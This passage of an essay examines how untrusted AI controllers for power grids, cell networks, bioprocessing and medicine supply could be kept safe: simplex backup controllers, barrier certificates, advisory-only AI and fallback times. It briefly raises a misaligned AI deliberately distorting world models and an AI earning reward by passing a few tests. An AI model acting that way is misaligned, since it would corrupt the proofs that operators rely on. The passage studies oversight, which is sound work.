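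They also warn that runtime checks and emergency responses make a system more complex and can cause failures of their own. They still favour guards because they consider it infeasible to understand AI components well enough for conventional assurance. They call proposals for guaranteed-safe AI "speculative". In practice, their approach has a lot in common with a gatekeeper, since both leave the AI untrusted and depend on the model that the check uses.

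Ammann sometimes relies on monitors where she has no proved limit on a model's error. Her example is a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was hard to model, so the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. By her account, this worked well enough for the robot to beat most people, though nobody proved a limit on the error. She suggests that a monitor could notice when the ball behaves differently from the simulation and switch to a backup. That is reasonable in a game where a mistake loses one point, but a grid controller may not get a second attempt.

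### How a backup controller takes over

Engineers call the standard arrangement *simplex*. An advanced controller, here the AI, normally runs the system. A baseline controller performs worse but is easier to verify. A decision module, which must also be trustworthy, switches between them.

The decision module has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the system within its limits. Suppose the voltage must stay below 1.10 times normal, and the backup can stop any rise, but only after the voltage has climbed another 0.015. The system is then *recoverable* only while the voltage is below 1.085. If the AI proposes a command at 1.06 that could raise the voltage by 0.02, the module allows it, because the result would be at most 1.08. If the voltage reaches 1.08 and the AI proposes the same command again, the result could be 1.10, which is too late for the backup. The module therefore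 switches to the backup at 1.08, and the voltage peaks at no more than 1.095.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) automated this for small local power systems. It uses a barrier certificate, a function that is positive only in states from which the backup can keep the system safe. At each step, the switching module predicts the function's value one control period ahead and subtracts the largest possible error in that prediction. The backup takes over if the result is zero or less, or if the system is near the edge of the region where the error estimate is valid. The AI regains control only when the function is far enough above zero to stay positive for several steps, which prevents constant switching between the two controllers.

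The researchers tested the method on a detailed simulator that the power industry uses. A neural network controlled the voltage of a solar installation, with a traditional droop controller as the backup. The system stayed safe even when the researchers attacked the neural network, and the module didn't switch to the backup too readily. This is good evidence that a backup can protect a small grid from a bad AI. But the microgrids had at most three energy sources, compared with millions in the candidate task, and the grid model did not represent customers' loads explicitly.

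More importantly, the attack targeted the neural network, not the meters or the world model. In the voltage example, if the decision module hands over to the backup at 1.08 but nearby plants disconnect, and the voltage climbs 0.03 before the backup stops it, the voltage will reach 1.11 even though the decision module followed its rule correctly. Simplex therefore removes the need to trust the AI, but most of δ remains because the certificate comes from the same world model.

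Another version of simplex does without a verified backup. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, require only a verified decision module. It works in four steps:

1. The AI proposes one command.
2. The backup controller proposes a whole plan that starts with that command and ends somewhere the system can safely stay for good.
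3. The decision module checks the plan against the model, allowing for every disturbance the model includes.
4. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

The safety proof is short. The system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one to follow, whatever the two controllers do. In one simulation, neural networks steered F-16 aircraft across a circle, and two collided. With the decision module, all 15 aircraft crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

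The method needs an accurate model, which Mehmood and colleagues do not consider unreasonable because ordinary control theory needs one too. It also needs a safe state in which the system can remain indefinitely. A car can pull over and a drone can land. But if batteries supply 100 MW to replace a failed plant and run out after half an hour, while the next plant takes 90 minutes to start, the backup plan fails the check. The AI then has to avoid any state in which it might need that plan. It can do so by keeping a plant warm, which is one of the costs that Dalrymple hoped AI would reduce.

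### Asking less of the AI

Ammann's 2026 thesis describes two forms of application. In one, an AI controller runs the system with a monitor and a backup controller, and the guarantee covers all three together. In the other, the AI only gives advice, and each recommendation comes with a guarantee relative to a formal model.

Limiting the AI to advice makes it safer if a person has time to check each recommendation and reject the bad ones. Britain's grid control room took more than 200,000 actions in June 2026, about one every 13 seconds. Nobody could examine recommendations at that rate, so the staff would mostly approve them and the AI would effectively control the grid. A planner who picks a supplier once a month has time to call the factory about a strike she has read about. Advice therefore suits logistics much better than grid control, though it leaves the planner responsible for everything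 outside the model, which the proof doesn't cover.

Another way to narrow the task is to prove a property of one component under stated assumptions about the rest of the system. An aggregator could guarantee that its batteries never change their total output by more than 2 MW a second while the voltage is within limits. The grid operator could then use that figure in its own proof. Each side has less to prove, and the voltage assumption is explicit, so someone can test it.

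The combination can still fail. The operator may be relying on the batteries to keep the voltage within limits, while the batteries' guarantee holds only if the voltage is already within those limits. A large disturbance could break both conditions at once, and each company could still show that it had met its guarantee. Bloomfield and Rushby note that many serious accidents come from components that each work as required but interact in unexpected ways, often because the designers drew the system's boundary too narrowly. For example, most of Spain's renewable plants were following their rules as the voltage rose.

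Changing the task can help more. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a driverless shuttle its own fenced track, so that it no longer has to recognise pedestrians. In response to critics who say that nobody can prove a DNA sequence harmless, Omohundro proposes that a synthesis machine make only sequences on an approved list, which the machine can check without any knowledge of biology. A grid operator could likewise let an AI choose among 50 network layouts that engineers have already tested. Checking that the AI's choice is one of the 50 would be trivial, but the operator would lose some of the savings because the AI could not look for a better layout.

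Narrowing the AI's task loses very little of the benefit in cell sleeping. The operator can restrict the AI to adjusting the thresholds within a tested range, and the trials suggest that fixed thresholds already capture most of the energy savings. Narrowing the grid task loses more, because its value comes from coordinating many devices in situations that engineers have not worked through beforehand.

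### Where each system can fall back

Stopping a machine often makes it safe. The mixing tank is safe once its blades are still, and a robot arm that has stopped won't hit anyone. But stopping a grid causes the blackout that the controller was meant to prevent. Even disconnecting some customers to save the rest does harm, and in Spain it raised the voltage further.

A grid's backup also has very little time to act. A grid supplying 30,000 MW might have enough energy in its rotating machines to meet that demand for four seconds. If it suddenly loses 1,000 MW of generation, its frequency starts to fall from 50 hertz by about 0.2 hertz a second. If automatic systems begin cutting off customers at 49.2 hertz, the backup has less than four seconds to prevent that. With half as many rotating machines, it has less than two. That is enough time for automatic reserves to respond, but not for a person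 who has to read an alert.

A sleeping cell is the opposite case, because the fallback is simply to switch it on. Waking is quick, and a false alarm mainly wastes some electricity. The weak point is that cells relying on a central system to wake them could stay asleep during an outage in that system.

A cell culture can't be paused either, because the cells keep using oxygen. If a litre of culture holds 0.1 millimoles of dissolved oxygen and the cells use 1.5 millimoles an hour, the oxygen lasts four minutes. A conventional controller that is already running can take over well within that time. But it can't undo what the AI did to the culture over the previous two days, so the batch may be lost. The staff and the vessel are still safe, and a quality test can keep the product from patients.

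A halted supply chain fails gradually. A warehouse with 171 packs of a medicine and weekly demand of 100 can supply its customers for 12 days without deliveries. Planners can use that time to call suppliers and book vans as they did before. If panic buying raises demand to 500 packs a week, they have less than two and a half days. This fallback also gets worse if the company dismisses the planners, or if the AI saves money by reducing stock.

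| Candidate task | Apparent score | Revised score | Time available | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids: balancing with small devices | 2 | 1–2 | Seconds | Conventional reserves can take over from a failed AI if they are already running, but cutting off customers does harm |
| Telecommunications: cell sleeping | 3 | 2–3 | About a second to wake, longer from the deepest sleep | Waking the cells is safe, if each site can do it without a central command |
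| Manufacturing: biopharmaceutical process | 2 | 2 | Minutes for oxygen | A conventional controller protects people and equipment, but may not save the batch |
| Logistics: medicine supply | 2 | 2 | Days, while stock lasts | Planners can take over, except when the medicine is already scarce |

The grid scores a 2 only if the operator keeps enough fast reserves to run it without the AI. If the operator retired those reserves because the AI had worked well for a few years, the score would fall to 1, and the savings would look like a success until the AI failed.

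### What better AI can supply

AI is already making proofs easier to produce. Ammann reported in early 2025 that the best success rate on miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems for automated provers, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Her 2026 thesis cites a November 2025 paper in *Nature* on AI that does formal mathematics at the level of school olympiads. According to ARIA's interview with davidad, this work suits AI training because a proof-checker accepts a program only if it is proven correct in every case, so an AI can't easily earn a reward by passing a few tests.

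According to Ammann, a conventional proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. She suggests training a second network to act as the certificate, which is hard to find but much easier to check. This should help with the grid's weak score for checkable proof. Damare and colleagues implemented a method of this kind, although they derived the certificates for their microgrid experiments without a neural network. The method trains a small network as a candidate barrier certificate, then uses an optimisation program to look for a state that breaks the required conditions. If the program finds one, that state becomes new training data and the process repeats. Only the final check has to be right, however many candidates failed before it.

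Models are harder to produce than proofs, because an olympiad problem comes with its assumptions written down. Dickson expected AI to help much less with modelling until it became superhuman, since human experts had spent millions of hours on it without success. That seems too pessimistic for infrastructure, where NERC's models are often wrong because nobody took responsibility for checking them, a problem that cheap expert labour is well suited to fix. Ammann's thesis mentions a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would have taken engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. An AI that can do this can probably also turn plant manuals and maintenance logs into a draft grid model.

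The comparison is limited because someone rebuilding a program can run the original and compare the results, while someone checking a model of a neighbourhood's grid has to measure the neighbourhood. Ammann also doesn't want AI to write world models unsupervised, because a mistake in the model, or a deliberate distortion by a misaligned AI, would carry over into every later proof. The need for people to review the drafts will limit how fast world models can be written.

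AI can reduce the amount of measuring but can't replace it. At five plants a week, testing the relays at 2,000 plants would take almost eight years. If an AI compared the plants' records with past disturbances and picked out the 200 most doubtful, engineers could test those in 40 weeks. They would still have to visit each of the 200, and for the other 1,800 they would be relying on the AI's judgement that the records looked right.

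Firms that respond to the controller pose a different kind of problem, because they will have AI too. An operator could use AI to search its market rules for profitable tricks before deployment, which would be much better than waiting for a regulator to find them afterwards. But a power company can run the same search, and it needs to find only one trick that the operator missed. Better AI on both sides doesn't obviously make the firms' behaviour easier to bound. Cost-based payments or firm contracts would help more with that, and they don't require AI.

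Those changes need legal authority. Red Eléctrica had proposed a rule requiring all generators to control voltage, but the rule was still awaiting approval when the grid collapsed. An AI could have drafted it in minutes, and perhaps proved that it would have kept the voltage within limits, but the draft and the proof would not have bound any plant to follow it. Ammann writes that the value of a proof depends on who is prepared to act on it, and her programme funds work on how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable. When medicines run short, someone has to decide which hospital goes without, and that hospital will want to know who had the right to decide.
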